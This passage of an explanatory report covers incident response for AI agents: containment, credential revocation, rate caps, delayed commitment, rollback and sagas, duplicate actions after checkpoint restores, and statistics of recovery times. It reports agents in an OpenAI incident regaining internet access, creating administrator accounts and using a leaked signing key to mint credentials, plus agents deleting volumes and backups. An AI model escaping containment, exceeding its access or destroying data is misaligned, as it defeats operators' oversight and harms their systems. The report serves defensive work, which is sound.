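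Responders should next contain any agents to which the first one delegated work. *Revoco* records where each grant of authority came from, so revoking one grant also revokes everything derived from it. Without such a record, responders would have to search for other agents one by one. They should also look for scheduled jobs, new accounts and mail-forwarding rules that the agent created. Scheduled jobs are easy to miss before they run.

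Finally, responders need to hold queued actions, because refunds waiting at the payment provider and emails waiting to go out will go through even if the agent is stopped. It's better to freeze the queue than to empty it, since some of the refunds will be genuine.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders at OpenAI ended six groups of programs that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had made. An earlier attempt at containment had given them reason to be thorough. OpenAI had brought a rebuilt Artifactory online at 01:16 on 6 July, about five and a half hours after the security incident of 5 July. Less than two days later, agents were using it to reach the internet again. Recording containment as complete on 6 July would therefore have produced a short time to contain, even though the containment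 failed.

The retailer can guard against this by watching for a while before it closes the case. If harmful actions start again within, say, 24 hours, it should resume timing and count the whole period as exposure.

### Time to revoke

RockCyber's *The AI incident recovery readiness audit* (2026) proposes measuring *time to revoke*, the time from detection until the agent is provably unable to act through any of its tools. The proof is important because some services keep accepting a credential after someone revokes it, until a stored permission expires.

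To test revocation, responders can use the agent's credentials to attempt a harmless action with each tool, such as editing a test customer's record. Every attempt has to fail. Responders should also try to renew the credentials, since a service may reject an expired credential and then issue a replacement.

Time to revoke can be shorter than time to contain because it covers only the agent's own access. In a drill at the retailer, the steps might look like this:

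| Time since detection | Event |
|---|---|
| 0:20 | The engineer stops the agent's process |
| 0:50 | She revokes its credentials |
| 1:40 | Every tool refuses a test action, which ends the time to revoke |
| 2:20 | She ends a second agent and disables a scheduled job |
| 3:00 | She confirms that the refund and email queues are on hold, which ends the time to contain |

If she had to sign in to three separate services, this could easily take longer than three minutes.

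Responders also have to consider credentials that nobody gave the agent. In the OpenAI incident, agents obtained the key that Artifactory used to sign administrator credentials. On 19 July, agents running a different model found this key among material left by earlier agents and used it to create a new administrator credential. Deleting the old accounts would not have stopped them, because anyone with the key could create new credentials. If an agent may have copied a signing key, revocation isn't complete until the operator has replaced the key.

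The same incident shows why we need to define when containment is complete. OpenAI removed the known accounts and cut off outside network access on 20 July, one day after the alert. It reported that all workloads from the model family were shut down by 23 July, then found one more version and shut it down on 29 July. Containment took one, four or ten days, depending on which date counts as the end. One day is reasonable if the network block left the remaining agents unable to do harm, but ten is safer if OpenAI could not verify that.

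### Damage from stopping halfway

Stopping an agent quickly can leave a system in a bad state. Suppose the support agent issues a refund and then marks the order as refunded. If the engineer kills it between the two steps, the customer has the money but the order isn't marked as refunded, so another agent may issue the refund again. An agent that moves records by deleting and re-creating them could leave some missing if stopped partway. In the NIST workshop document, Robert Saul, who runs a customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, lists killing an agent mid-workflow as a difficult containment choice.

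The simplest protection is to group dependent changes into a single transaction where the software allows it. Payments usually involve a separate company, so the retailer can't put a refund and a database update into one transaction. But it can instead attach a unique number to each refund request so the payment provider can recognize and ignore repeats.

Another option is to stop the agent in two stages. The control software first refuses new tasks and gives any step already under way ten seconds to finish, then kills the process. At the retailer's usual rates, ten more seconds would allow at most seven edits, one refund and two emails, which is probably acceptable if the delay prevents a batch of half-finished records. The engineer also needs an immediate stop for cases where the delay would do more harm, such as when the agent is deleting a database or sending out confidential files. With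 either kind of stop, responders should save a list of unfinished steps for whoever restores the system.

### Calculating the harm during exposure

If an agent does harm at a steady rate $r$, and $T_d$ and $T_c$ are the times to detect and to contain, the amount of harm is:

$$H = r(T_d + T_c)$$

The retailer's limits give an exposure window of 12 + 3 = 15 minutes. Cutting detection to six minutes would shorten the window to nine:

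| Action | Rate per minute | 15-minute window | 9-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address edits | 40 | 600 | 360 |
| Refunds of $60 | 5 | 75 ($4,500) | 45 ($2,700) |
| Emails | 10 | 150 | 90 |

Each minute saved in either detection or containment prevents up to 40 wrong edits, $300 in wrong refunds and 10 wrong emails, so the retailer should shorten whichever is cheaper to shorten. Halving its three-minute containment time would save only a minute and a half, while detection has more room for improvement.

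These figures assume that every action is wrong. If only a tenth of the edits were wrong, a 15-minute window would leave 60 to correct, though staff would have to find them among 540 good ones. Errors may also take longer to notice when they are less frequent. For a real incident, the retailer should count the harmful actions in its log and use the formula mainly for planning.

### Limits for damage that is too fast to catch

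The formula fails when the agent runs out of things to damage. If there are $N$ items at risk, the harm can't exceed $N$:

$$H = \min\big(N,\ r(T_d + T_c)\big)$$

Once the window is longer than $N/r$, the damage is complete, and faster detection prevents none of it unless it shortens the window to less than $N/r$. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, so faster detection could only have started the repair sooner. Only limits that the operator sets beforehand can reduce harm that happens this quickly.

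A *rate cap* limits how much an agent can change in a given time. In the September 2026 deletion of 48,218 files, a cap of 100 files a minute would have limited the loss in the first 30 seconds to 50 files instead of about 14,000. But a legitimate deletion of that size would take eight hours under the same cap, so the operator needs a way to approve large jobs.

Caps have to apply to effects rather than calls. The PocketOS agent deleted a whole storage volume with one call, which a limit of one call a minute would have allowed. A cap at the normal working rate does nothing if the agent makes its mistakes at that rate. The retailer's agent normally issues five refunds a minute, so a cap of five would still allow $4,500 in wrong refunds in 15 minutes. A cap of two would reduce this to $1,800 but would leave many customers waiting.

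A preset limit on the total can work better than detection for actions that nobody can undo. *Revoco* simulated a fraud involving six irreversible payments, with a human approver who agreed to everything. Detection alone let four payments through, because the detector needed to see several before it could recognize a suspicious burst. A preset budget for irreversible actions let two through, and a tighter budget let through one. This was a single scripted scenario, so the exact numbers don't generalize. But any detector that waits for a pattern has the same problem, because the harmful actions that form the pattern have already happened by the time it recognizes them.

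*Delayed commitment* means that an action waits for a set time before it takes effect, and someone can cancel it in the meantime. If every action waits $h$ minutes and responders freeze the queue when they contain the agent, the harm is:

$$H = r\max(0,\ T_d + T_c - h)$$

Here the detection time runs from the first harmful request, since a held action has no effect yet. Suppose the retailer holds emails for 10 minutes and refunds for 30. With a 15-minute window, 50 of the 150 wrong emails would go out and none of the wrong refunds would. If the retailer also cut detection to six minutes, the window would be shorter than the email hold, so no wrong emails would go out. Faster detection becomes useful again because the retailer can still cancel the held actions.

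This works only if a monitor can examine actions while they wait. If the retailer learns of bad emails from the people who receive them, a 10-minute hold delays the complaints by 10 minutes and prevents no harm. Shi and DiFranzo similarly note that human approval comes too late if the approver sees a payment or message after it has been sent.

Deletion can also be delayed. A hosting company could remove a deleted volume from the live system at once but wait 48 hours before erasing it. The customer's service would still go down, but someone who noticed within ten minutes, as PocketOS's founder did, could cancel the deletion without asking whether a backup existed. The agent must not have permission to shorten the delay or empty the store of deleted volumes.

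Holds are annoying when speed matters, so the retailer shouldn't apply the same one to every action. A customer who has asked for a password-reset link won't want to wait ten minutes for it, but few people would notice a half-hour delay to a refund that takes days to reach their account. The warehouse's five-hour hold already gives address changes a suitable delay.

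## Restoring what the agent changed

Fifteen minutes after onset, the retailer has contained its support agent. In the worst case, the agent has left 600 wrong addresses, 75 wrong refunds and 150 wrong emails, and the retailer has 225 minutes left to correct the addresses. The addresses are in its own database, so it can restore the old values. The refunds and emails have gone out through other companies' systems, so the most it can do is compensate for them.

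### Snapshots and transaction logs

A *snapshot* is a copy of a system's state at one moment. Many file systems can take one almost instantly because they leave the existing data in place and write later changes elsewhere, so the snapshot takes up space only as data changes. The main weakness is the gap between snapshots. If the retailer takes one every hour and the agent starts doing damage 50 minutes after the latest one, restoring it loses the 50 minutes of good work before onset, as well as everything done after onset.

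A *transaction log* fills this gap. Many databases write each change to a log before applying it, mainly to recover from crashes. If the retailer keeps these logs, it can load a full backup and replay the changes up to any moment, which is called *point-in-time recovery*. Here it would stop just before the first wrong edit. The logs have to run unbroken from the full backup to that edit, because the database can't skip a missing stretch. If the retailer stops the replay a minute too late, up to 40 wrong edits come back with the data.

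Point-in-time recovery also resets records that the agent never touched, so using it on the live database would erase legitimate work done since onset. It's usually better to run the recovery on a separate copy and use that copy to restore only the damaged records, while the live database stays up. The retailer's database keeps old values for 30 days, so the retailer can read the old addresses from that history without making a copy, unless the agent has damaged the history too.

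### Compensating in reverse order

The retailer, its payment provider and its email service can't group their changes into one transaction, so no single command can cancel them together.

The usual solution is the *saga* pattern, which database researchers introduced in 1987. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted it for groups of AI agents. Each step $T_i$ takes effect separately and has a compensating step $C_i$. To undo everything, the software runs the compensating steps in reverse:

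$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n, \quad C_n, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

One example is a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the software cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the first flight. The traveler may still owe cancellation fees, so the cancellations leave an acceptable state but not the original one.

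The sequence of repairs matters because later steps can depend on earlier ones. Suppose the retailer's agent creates a replacement order and then charges a delivery fee to it. If the repair deletes the order first, there may be nothing left to refund the fee against. SagaLLM also records which steps depend on which, so it can leave unaffected bookings alone.

A saga normally starts compensating when a step fails, but a harmful agent's steps often all succeed. Compensating in reverse order still works in that case, but it starts later, when other people may already have acted on the results. A compensating step can fail too, so the repair program has to record which compensating steps have finished.

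Chang and Geng tested SagaLLM on four scheduling problems in March 2025. In one, a traffic jam disrupts plans to get guests to a wedding. DeepSeek R1's revised plan sent a driver to the airport although he had already arrived, while SagaLLM handled the change correctly. This result is good evidence for keeping a record of completed actions outside the model. The tests don't show how well the system reverses real bookings, because they were planning exercises and produced no recovery rates or times.

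*Planarian* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) combines snapshots with compensation. Its system runs the agent's programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment on the local machine. To record a state, the system waits for current tool calls to finish, freezes the sandbox, saves its files and running programs, and records how many calls the agent has made to remote services. To return to that state, it compensates for every later remote call, newest first, and then restores the sandbox. Restoring only the sandbox could leave it inconsistent with the remote services. For example, if the agent had changed a database and written a local report about the changes, the restore could remove the report but leave the changes in place.

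For databases, Planarian saves the affected rows before each change and the identifiers of the changed rows after it, in the same transaction as the change. It can then restore rows the agent altered or deleted and remove rows the agent added. Planarian rejects any request it can't compensate for, so the retailer's agent probably couldn't send emails through it.

Saving the state after every request and then rolling back added about 3% to the total time on 50 database tasks and about 1% on nine system administration tasks. Operators therefore have little reason to save state rarely, at least on systems like these. But the tests measured speed, and Planarian guarantees consistency only if nobody else changes the part of the remote service that the agent uses. The retailer's customers and staff change the same database all day, so restoring old values could erase their work.

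STRATUS, a system of agents for operating cloud services, uses a safety property called transactional no-regression as a rollback mechanism, according to the survey *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026). The survey found that evidence for rollback and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments, and it identified only one study of agent applications in production.

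### Why a restored agent can repeat an action

Many agent frameworks can save a *checkpoint* of the agent itself, meaning its conversation, plan and progress, and later restart it from there. This is useful after a crash, but the restored agent has no record of anything it did after the checkpoint.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to send $500 to Bob. The agent makes the payment, then contacts a receipt service that Bob controls. The service returns a malformed reply that crashes the agent, and the framework restores the checkpoint from before the payment. The agent then sends the $500 again, so Bob receives $1,000 in total.

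Giving each request a unique number, as the retailer can for refunds, doesn't reliably prevent duplicates after a restore. Ordinary software sends the same number when it retries, but a language model writes the request again and may invent a new number, in which case the bank processes it as a separate, legitimate payment. Zheng and colleagues tested this using Claude Code, with a Qwen model doing the reasoning and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate payment, and none of the ten without one did. The test was small and they designed it to expose the problem, but they also found reports of repeated tool calls or related faults in all 12 frameworks they surveyed.

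Restoring a checkpoint can also restore permissions the agent has already used. If a manager approves one deletion with a single-use token, an agent restored to the moment after approval still holds the token and has no memory of using it. Both attempts to reuse a token succeeded when the service checked only that the token was genuine, but the service refused every attempt when it kept its own list of used tokens. Ding and colleagues therefore argue that a rollback should have to satisfy safety rules, including never giving an agent more authority than it had.

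Actions can also be repeated when no checkpoint is involved. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah et al., 2026) ran each task twice, once normally and once with a fault in which the remote service made the change but its confirmation never arrived. Agents completed 83.5% of the normal runs. Among the tasks they could complete normally, they recovered from the fault in only 46.7%. Agents that simply tried again caused duplicate effects in 53% of trials.

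Unique request numbers eliminated duplicates in the three of 12 tasks where the service checked them. In five tasks where the service had no protection against repeats, every trial produced a duplicate, with or without the numbers. The main tests used two small models, though commercial models showed a similar gap between completing a task and recovering from a fault. The retailer should find out which of its services check request numbers, because the numbers prevent duplicates only on those services.

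A log of the changes an agent has sent to other systems offers more general protection. Software outside the agent records each change and the reply. After a restore, the software checks each new request against the log. If the agent has already made that request, the software returns the recorded reply instead of sending the request again. TOOLPRO, described in *Beyond Static Endpoints* (2026), does this for completed changes but still forwards requests that only read data, which are safe to repeat. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes a similar approach in Crab, a system for restoring agents' sandboxes.

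A repeated request is hard to recognize when the agent has reworded it. Zheng and colleagues propose using a small language model to compare the details that express intent, such as the amount and the recipient, and ignore those that change between attempts, such as the time. A request with a different recipient would be blocked until someone explicitly approved it as a new action. They haven't built or tested this, and the model could miss a repeat or mistake a new request for one. For example, two genuine $60 refunds to one customer look very much like one refund sent twice.

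The log can also contain a request with no reply, if the connection failed before the reply arrived. The software should then query the service to check whether the change went through before it resends anything.

### Keeping recovery out of the agent's reach

None of this helps if the agent can delete the backups or edit the log. In past incidents, some agents destroyed backups by accident because the backups were stored beside the data.

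*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) treats the agent as completely untrusted. The agent can propose an action, but a separate program checks it and carries it out. That program also saves the existing state before any destructive action, and the agent can't change the program or its rules. The default version blocked 98.9% of 280 simulated attacks, but this measures prevention, not how reliably the saved state can be restored. The design still makes sense for recovery because the saved copy doesn't depend on the agent's honesty or competence.

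An operator can apply the same principle without adopting a whole new system:

- Keep at least one backup in an account where none of the agent's credentials work.
- Set a minimum retention period that nobody can shorten, including administrators, because an agent may find an administrator's password.
- Give the repair program its own credentials, and keep them locked away until responders need them.
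- Protect logs and histories of old values in the same way, because the repair may depend on them.

Operators should then test these protections. A tester can use the agent's own credentials to try to delete a test backup, shorten its retention period and read the repair credentials, and every attempt should fail.

Planarian is less strict, since it can offer rollback to the agent as a tool. This is useful when the agent tries several approaches. In a version of the Mario game, an agent that could go back and retry scored 15 times as high as one that couldn't. But the operator still needs a separate backup, because the agent could use the rollback tool badly.

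### Undoing the damage without erasing later work

Returning a system to its earlier state may look like a perfect recovery but destroy the work people have done since. *Can You Undo It?*, the study by Waghmare and Sufi that proposed the R0 to R4 classes, tests this with files, Git and a small database.

For files, they let an agent's tool edit a text, sometimes made a later legitimate edit, and then tried three ways to undo the agent's change. The simplest was to put back the whole original file. A more cautious method did this only if nobody had changed the file since the agent. The last was a *three-way merge*, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version to separate the agent's change from later ones. They repeated each combination with four versions of the text, and all four gave the same result:

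| Later legitimate edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| In a separate paragraph | Later work erased | Stops, file left as it is | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
| On the same line | Later work erased | Stops, file left as it is | Stops, file left as it is |

Restoring the whole file erased later work in all eight cases where there was some. The merge is clearly the best of the three methods, but it can't determine what a line should contain when both the agent and a person have changed it. Stopping is the right response in that case, although the agent's mistake stays in the file until someone fixes it.

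Git, which most developers use to keep versions of their files, gave less predictable results. The registry had labeled making a *commit*, which saves a developer's work in Git, as exactly restorable. In ordinary cases, the documented undo command restored everything that Waghmare and Sufi measured. But if the agent made its commit while a developer was partway through merging two lines of work, the command restored the files and lost Git's record that a merge was in progress. The developer could then finish the work without noticing that Git no longer treated it as a merge.

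In another Git test, the rollback failed more obviously. A colleague had committed after the agent, so the command to go back one commit removed the colleague's commit and left the agent's in place, although the colleague's file was still on disk. A simple check that the agent's commit was still the latest prevented this, again by stopping the rollback.

Waghmare and Sufi also used SQLite, a small database that runs inside other programs. If the agent created a table and someone later added a row to it, deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the new row. This would have passed a test that only compared the database with its original state.

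The most useful SQLite result for the retailer concerns changes to existing records. The database's rollback command did nothing because the agent's change was already final. Waghmare and Sufi had saved the old values, so they used a conditional update, which restores the old value only if the record still contains the value the agent wrote. This corrected the damaged record without undoing later changes to other records. If someone had since changed the same record, the update did nothing.

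All of these tests used small examples on one computer, and the later changes were always complete before the recovery began, so they don't show what happens if a customer saves a new address while the repair program is checking the old one. Putting the check and the correction into a single database command should prevent most such collisions. The sample is far too small to estimate how often an undo fails in practice, but it does show that a recovery test has to check what happened to later changes as well as to the agent's mistake.

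### What people want from a recovery

It's fairly clear how to repair a wrong address, but an agent could respond to other kinds of harm in several ways. An agent that has installed malicious software could disconnect the computer, remove the program, restore a backup or wipe the disk, and each option has different drawbacks for the user.

Li and colleagues treat this as an optimization problem. A recovery is a sequence of states and actions $\tau$ that starts in a harmful state and ends in a final state $s_T$. They look for the policy $\pi$, a way of choosing actions, that gives the best recovery on average:

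$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[R(\tau)\mid\pi\big] \qquad \text{provided that } s_T \in S_{\text{safe}}$$

$R(\tau)$ is a score for how well the recovery matches what people want, and $S_{\text{safe}}$ is the set of safe states. A state can count as safe even if some harm remains, as long as the agent has repaired what it can. Speed affects the score, but there is no fixed time limit, so the retailer would have to add its 240-minute target as a further condition.

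To find out what people want, Li and colleagues first asked 20 people with programming skills to compare pairs of recovery plans and explain their choices. From the 40 responses they derived eight qualities:

| Quality | What makes a plan better |
|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | It deals with all the harm |
| Focus | It avoids unnecessary changes |
| Likelihood of success | It will probably work |
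| Speed | Someone can carry it out quickly |
| Long-term resolution | It keeps the harm from happening again |
| Side harms | It causes little new damage |
| Communication | It keeps the people affected informed |
| Autonomy | It respects users' choices |

They then collected 1,130 judgments, each comparing two plans, from 230 people. (Li and colleagues give the number as 1,150 in their conference abstract.) People tended to prefer fast, narrowly targeted plans, even when those plans were less thorough or did less to prevent a recurrence. Their priorities also varied with the situation. For example, they cared more about communication and autonomy in mental health support, and more about speed in routing city traffic.

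People often disagreed about which plan was better. Two people rated each of 130 pairs, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.15, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If each plan was equally likely to be chosen, they agreed about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Li and colleagues see this as a real difference in values, but some of it may also be noise, since it is hard to compare two plans for an imaginary incident on eight qualities. Either way, an operator shouldn't rely on a general model of human preferences to determine what its own customers would want, and should decide its priorities before an incident.

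#### Testing recovery with BackBench

Li and colleagues also built BackBench, a set of 50 recovery tasks on a simulated Linux desktop. The tasks cover lost availability, financial harm, damaged data, deliberate misuse and security problems. The limit is either 15 or 50 steps. In one task, the agent has posted a file with sensitive employee information in a public chat channel. It deletes the message, checks who still has access, shares the file in the right channel and explains the mistake.

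Li and colleagues compared three versions of an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The basic version simply tried to recover. The other two chose among ten candidate plans before acting. One used another language model to compare the plans on the eight qualities, and the other used a small *reward model*, which the researchers had trained on the human judgments to predict which plan people would prefer.

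People then compared the resulting recoveries in pairs. Li and colleagues converted these choices into Elo points, a rating scale best known from chess. The version with the reward model scored 120 points above the basic agent and 45 above the version that used the written qualities. Li and colleagues estimate that people would prefer its recoveries to the basic agent's 67% of the time and to the other version's about 56% of the time.

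The 120-point gain is convincing, so comparing several plans before starting a repair seems worthwhile. The 45-point gain may not be real, because it falls within the study's confidence intervals and an automated judge ranked the two versions in the opposite order.

Elo points also measure only which recovery people preferred, not how often the agent removed the harm, and a preferred recovery can still leave the system unsafe. The study assumes that the harm has already been detected and gives the agent a description of what went wrong. BackBench therefore measures the quality of the repair but not the time taken to detect the harm, which is often the slowest part.

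### Whether the agent should repair its own damage

The agent that caused the harm is already running, has the right tools and may remember what it did. If it has just overwritten a private draft, having it restore the previous version is quick and carries little risk. In larger incidents, there are good reasons to use something other than that agent for the repair.

Like the Gemini agent described earlier, an agent may still believe whatever led to its mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs by groups of agents, mostly on research questions. In 72% of them, evidence against the error appeared before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but none of the responses removed the error. Restoring the agent to just before its mistake would have been enough in 35 runs, but in 56 the fault was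 in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. An AI model made these classifications. Because all the runs failed, they don't show how often agents correct themselves, but they do suggest that an agent that hasn't noticed its own mistake is a poor choice to assess the damage.

BackBench doesn't settle the question, because its harmful states are set up in advance. The agent is told that it caused the harm, but it starts with an accurate description of the situation and without the mistaken beliefs that an agent that really caused it might have. The results are better evidence about how well a fresh agent would take over the repair.

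Having the agent repair its own damage also conflicts with containment. The engineer has just revoked the support agent's credentials, and restoring them would reopen the exposure window before anyone knows why the agent failed. If the agent was pursuing a goal other than its assigned one, it could use the repair to hide evidence or do more harm.

The retailer can still use AI for the repair. A fresh agent with read-only access could draft corrections from the logs, and a simple program with separate credentials could apply them after a trial on a copy of the database. Responders can ask the original agent what it was trying to do, as long as they check its answers against the logs. An independent check should determine whether the records are right, no matter who or what corrected them.

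### The retailer's repair

At minute 15, the retailer could restore its whole database to its state just before onset. This would remove all 600 wrong edits at once, but it could also erase 15 minutes of legitimate work. The retailer's recovery point objective allows a loss of only five minutes, so it decides to correct the records one by one.

The repair program takes the list of edits from the protected log. For each edit, it checks whether the record still contains the address the agent wrote and whether the customer had asked for a change of address. In 570 cases, nobody has changed the address since and the customer had made no request, so the old address is the right one. The program restores it and reads the record again to confirm the result. The whole process takes five minutes.

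An employee has to correct the other 30 records. Some customers had asked to change their address and the agent entered the new one incorrectly, so restoring the old address would also be wrong. Others noticed the mistake and corrected it themselves, or gave staff another address after onset. The employee reads the messages for each order, enters the customer's last genuine instruction and checks it, which takes six minutes per record.

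| Minutes after onset | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0 to 15 | The retailer detects the harm and contains the agent |
| 15 to 20 | The program restores and checks 570 addresses |
| 20 to 200 | An employee corrects and checks the other 30 |

Recovering the records therefore takes 200 minutes from onset, 40 fewer than the target, and no parcel has left for a wrong address. The time to restore is 185 minutes, 180 of which are spent on the 5% of records that the program couldn't correct. Adding a second employee would save 90 minutes, while making the program twice as fast would save only 2.5 minutes.

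The margin is also smaller than it looks. One employee, spending six minutes on each record, can correct only 36 between minute 20 and minute 240, so seven additional difficult cases would have made the retailer miss its target. Later detection would make such cases more common, because customers would have more time to change the damaged records.

While the employee works on the addresses, a colleague tells the 75 customers who received wrong refunds about the mistake and charges them again. Each charge has a request number based on the original refund, which the payment provider checks so that a repeated attempt can't charge anyone twice. The retailer gets back $2,700 of the $4,500, or 60%. The remaining charges fail, and the retailer decides not to pursue those customers for $60 each.

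It also sends a correction to everyone who received one of the 150 wrong emails, and counts all 150 emails as residue until someone has checked their contents. The records are correct by minute 200, and the residue is $1,800 and 150 emails.

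## Turning recovery times into a reliable measure

The retailer took 200 minutes from onset to correct its records. After a year with several such episodes, its managers will probably want a single number for how well recovery is going. Most organizations would give them the mean, which one bad case can distort. If five recoveries take 20, 30, 40, 60 and 100 minutes, the mean is 50. If a sixth takes 2,000 minutes because the first backup turns out to be damaged, the mean rises to 375, which isn't close to any of the six times. The median, or middle value, rises only from 40 to 50.

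Software failures have this pattern. The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) collects public reports of them, and according to InfoQ's *Analyzing Incident Data across Organizations*, 53% were over within two hours, while a few lasted far longer. The long ones aren't always serious. *Rethinking Reliability* (Nash, 2022) mentions one at the video company Wistia that lasted 116 hours because staff were updating some logs and weren't in a hurry.

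The mean time to detect can rise when detection improves, because it leaves out harm that was never detected. Suppose an operator's monitors catch eight of ten errors, each after 10 minutes, and miss the other two, so the mean is 10 minutes. If better monitors also catch the last two, after 600 minutes each, the mean rises to 128 minutes.

### Simulating an improvement

In *Incident Metrics in SRE*, Davidovič, an engineer at Google, tested whether the mean can reveal a real improvement. The test used incident records from three companies. A simulation split each company's incidents into two groups, shortened every incident in one group by 10% and compared the two means, then repeated this many times with different splits. The improvement was real in every run, so a good measure should nearly always have shown it.

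The mean recovery time often failed to show the improvement. Courtney Nash, who runs VOID, repeated the experiment with about 7,000 incidents from nine or ten companies. Nash reports that in both the original experiment and the repeat, the improved group had the longer mean about a third of the time. In other runs, the improvement looked much bigger than it was. Davidovič also ran the simulation with no improvement, and the mean still often seemed to get much better or much worse.

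This could easily fool someone reading a monthly chart. Surfing Complexity's *MTTR* (2024) simulated 25 incidents a month with a true mean of 15 minutes. Over the first year, the monthly mean started below five minutes, rose to about 12 in the third month, fell steadily until the eighth and rose sharply in the twelfth. A manager could have found an explanation for each change, even though all the incidents came from the same distribution. The simulation used a power law, under which extremely long incidents are more common than in most models of incident data, so it shows the problem at its worst. The post's author believes that real incidents follow a power law but offers no evidence.

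### Whether to give up on durations

In *Comparing Apples and Volkswagens*, Nash thinks organizations should stop using mean repair times. Nash traces the measure to factories, where the same parts break in much the same way and take a predictable time to fix. Software incidents differ from one another, and people often have to judge when one started and ended. Teams can also manipulate the number once it becomes a target. De Vesine and Luck (2025), in *Incident Management Metrics That Matter*, likewise warn of perverse incentives. In incidents caused by agents, the easiest manipulation would be to declare a recovery finished before anyone has verified the records.

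Nash also found no correlation between duration and severity across the roughly 7,000 incidents, apart from a tiny effect at two companies. This is a good reason not to use duration to compare an agent's nine-second deletion of a database with a week of slightly wrong prices. The objection to using duration is weaker when the harm is of one kind and accumulates at a known rate, as the retailer's refunds do.

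VOID recommends tracking how many people and teams an incident involves, studying near misses, and setting objectives for the service that customers receive. These would help explain why a recovery was slow. The retailer could use only the service objectives to check whether it corrected the addresses before the parcels left, and only if those objectives covered correct deliveries as well as a working website.

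People still disagree about the measure. In Google's *This is Fine! with Colette Alexander and Clint Byrum* (2026), a podcast recorded at a conference for reliability engineers, both guests complain that a keynote speaker had brought back the measure, which Byrum says Davidovič had already "killed".

Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, also rejects the ordinary mean but keeps the durations, summarizing them with the *geometric mean*. This averages the logarithms of the times and converts the result back into minutes. For the six recoveries above it is about 81 minutes, so the very long one still counts but no longer dominates. Data on how long utilities take to restore parts of the power grid also support using it. *How long is a resilience event in a transmission system?* (2022) found that the ordinary mean was uncertain by more than a factor of two with fewer than 30 restorations,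 while the geometric mean needed only 17 to bring the uncertainty below that level.

### How many incidents a comparison needs

Benninghoff assumed that incident durations are *lognormal*, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, and based the curve on one of Davidovič's three companies. In this distribution, half of incidents last less than 70 minutes, but one in 20 lasts more than nine hours. The ordinary mean is 153 minutes, longer than almost three quarters of incidents.

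If durations are lognormal, there is a simple formula for the number of incidents needed before and after a change to show that recovery has become faster:

$$n = \frac{2(z_1+z_2)^2 s^2}{\big(\ln(1-r)\big)^2}$$

- $n$ is the approximate number of incidents in each group.
- $r$ is the true reduction in duration, so 0.1 means that every incident is 10% shorter.
- $s$ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms of the durations. Benninghoff used 1.25, which puts about two thirds of incidents within a factor of 3.5 of the median.
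- $z_1$ sets how strong the evidence has to be. It is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5% significance, which would report a change in 5% of comparisons where there was none.
- $z_2$ sets the *power*, the chance of detecting a real change. It is 1.645 for 95% power.

With these values, the numerator is about 40.6. For a 10% improvement, the denominator is 0.0111, so each group needs about 3,660 incidents. For a 50% improvement, the denominator is 0.480, so each group needs about 85.

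Benninghoff used simulations instead of this formula, running 10,000 trials for each combination of sample size and improvement. A trial counted as a success if the improved group had the lower geometric mean and the difference was statistically significant. The two methods agree closely:

| True reduction | Incidents per group | Success rate in the simulations | Success rate from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
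| 10% | 100 | 9% | 9% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 47% | 47% |
| 10% | 2,000 | 76% | 76% |
| 10% | 4,000 | 96% | 96% |
| 25% | 100 | 38% | 37% |
| 50% | 100 | 97% | 98% |

This agreement confirms the arithmetic but not that real durations are lognormal, since both methods assume they are. VOID's 2022 report found that durations looked lognormal at some organizations and not at others.

The formula also helps explain Davidovič's result. *The Scary Truth About Incident Metrics* (Nash, 2022) lists 173, 103 and 609 incidents for the three companies in 2019. Splitting each company's incidents in half gives groups of about 86, 51 and 304. If $s$ is 1.25 at all three, even the geometric mean would look worse in about 29%, 33% and 15% of comparisons despite a real 10% improvement, and the ordinary mean is noisier. It is therefore unsurprising that comparisons of samples this small are wrong about a third of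 the time.

More incidents do help. In Nash's charts, a company with thousands of incidents came much closer to the right answer, though it was still wrong sometimes. CSO writes that the 2022 VOID report found no reliable fall in the mean after a 10% improvement "regardless of sample size", which is too strong.

Davidovič suggests that 500 incidents might be enough for the geometric mean to show a 10% improvement in recovery times, while Benninghoff suggests 4,000. Their estimates may differ because they define success differently. With 500 incidents per group, the geometric mean would fall about 91% of the time, but the change would be statistically significant only about 27% of the time.

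Few organizations can collect thousands of incidents. Benninghoff calculates that at 100 a year, one organization would need about 80 years to gather 4,000 before a change and 4,000 after it. Eighty organizations could do it in one year if they all used the same events to mark the start and end of recovery. Very large companies can instead compare their own teams. *DrP* (2025), which describes Meta's system for automating incident investigations, compares teams that used it with teams that didn't over the same period, with thousands of incidents in the data. The paper measures recovery time from detection, so the comparison can't show whether anyone noticed the problems sooner.

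The retailer has about four episodes of wrong refunds a year, so detecting even a 50% improvement would take more than 20 years of data on each side of the change. Detecting a 90% improvement would take only about eight episodes per group by the formula, and slightly more in practice because the approximation is rough for such small samples. Containment times could improve that much, for example if software revoked an agent's access within three minutes where an engineer now takes half an hour. Planned drills can also supply more observations than real incidents do.

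The required sample size also depends heavily on $s$. The value used here comes from ordinary software incidents, and agent incidents may vary more, since some recoveries take a minute and others take days. If $s$ were 2.5, every sample would have to be four times as large.

### What to report instead of the mean

For most deployments, it's more useful to ask whether recovery is good enough than whether it has improved by 10%. The following measures answer that question reasonably well:

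- the share of episodes recovered within the target time
- the median and 95th percentile of the recovery time
- the share of harmful actions that nobody detected
- the residue, in dollars, records or people affected

Operators should report each of them separately for each reversibility class.

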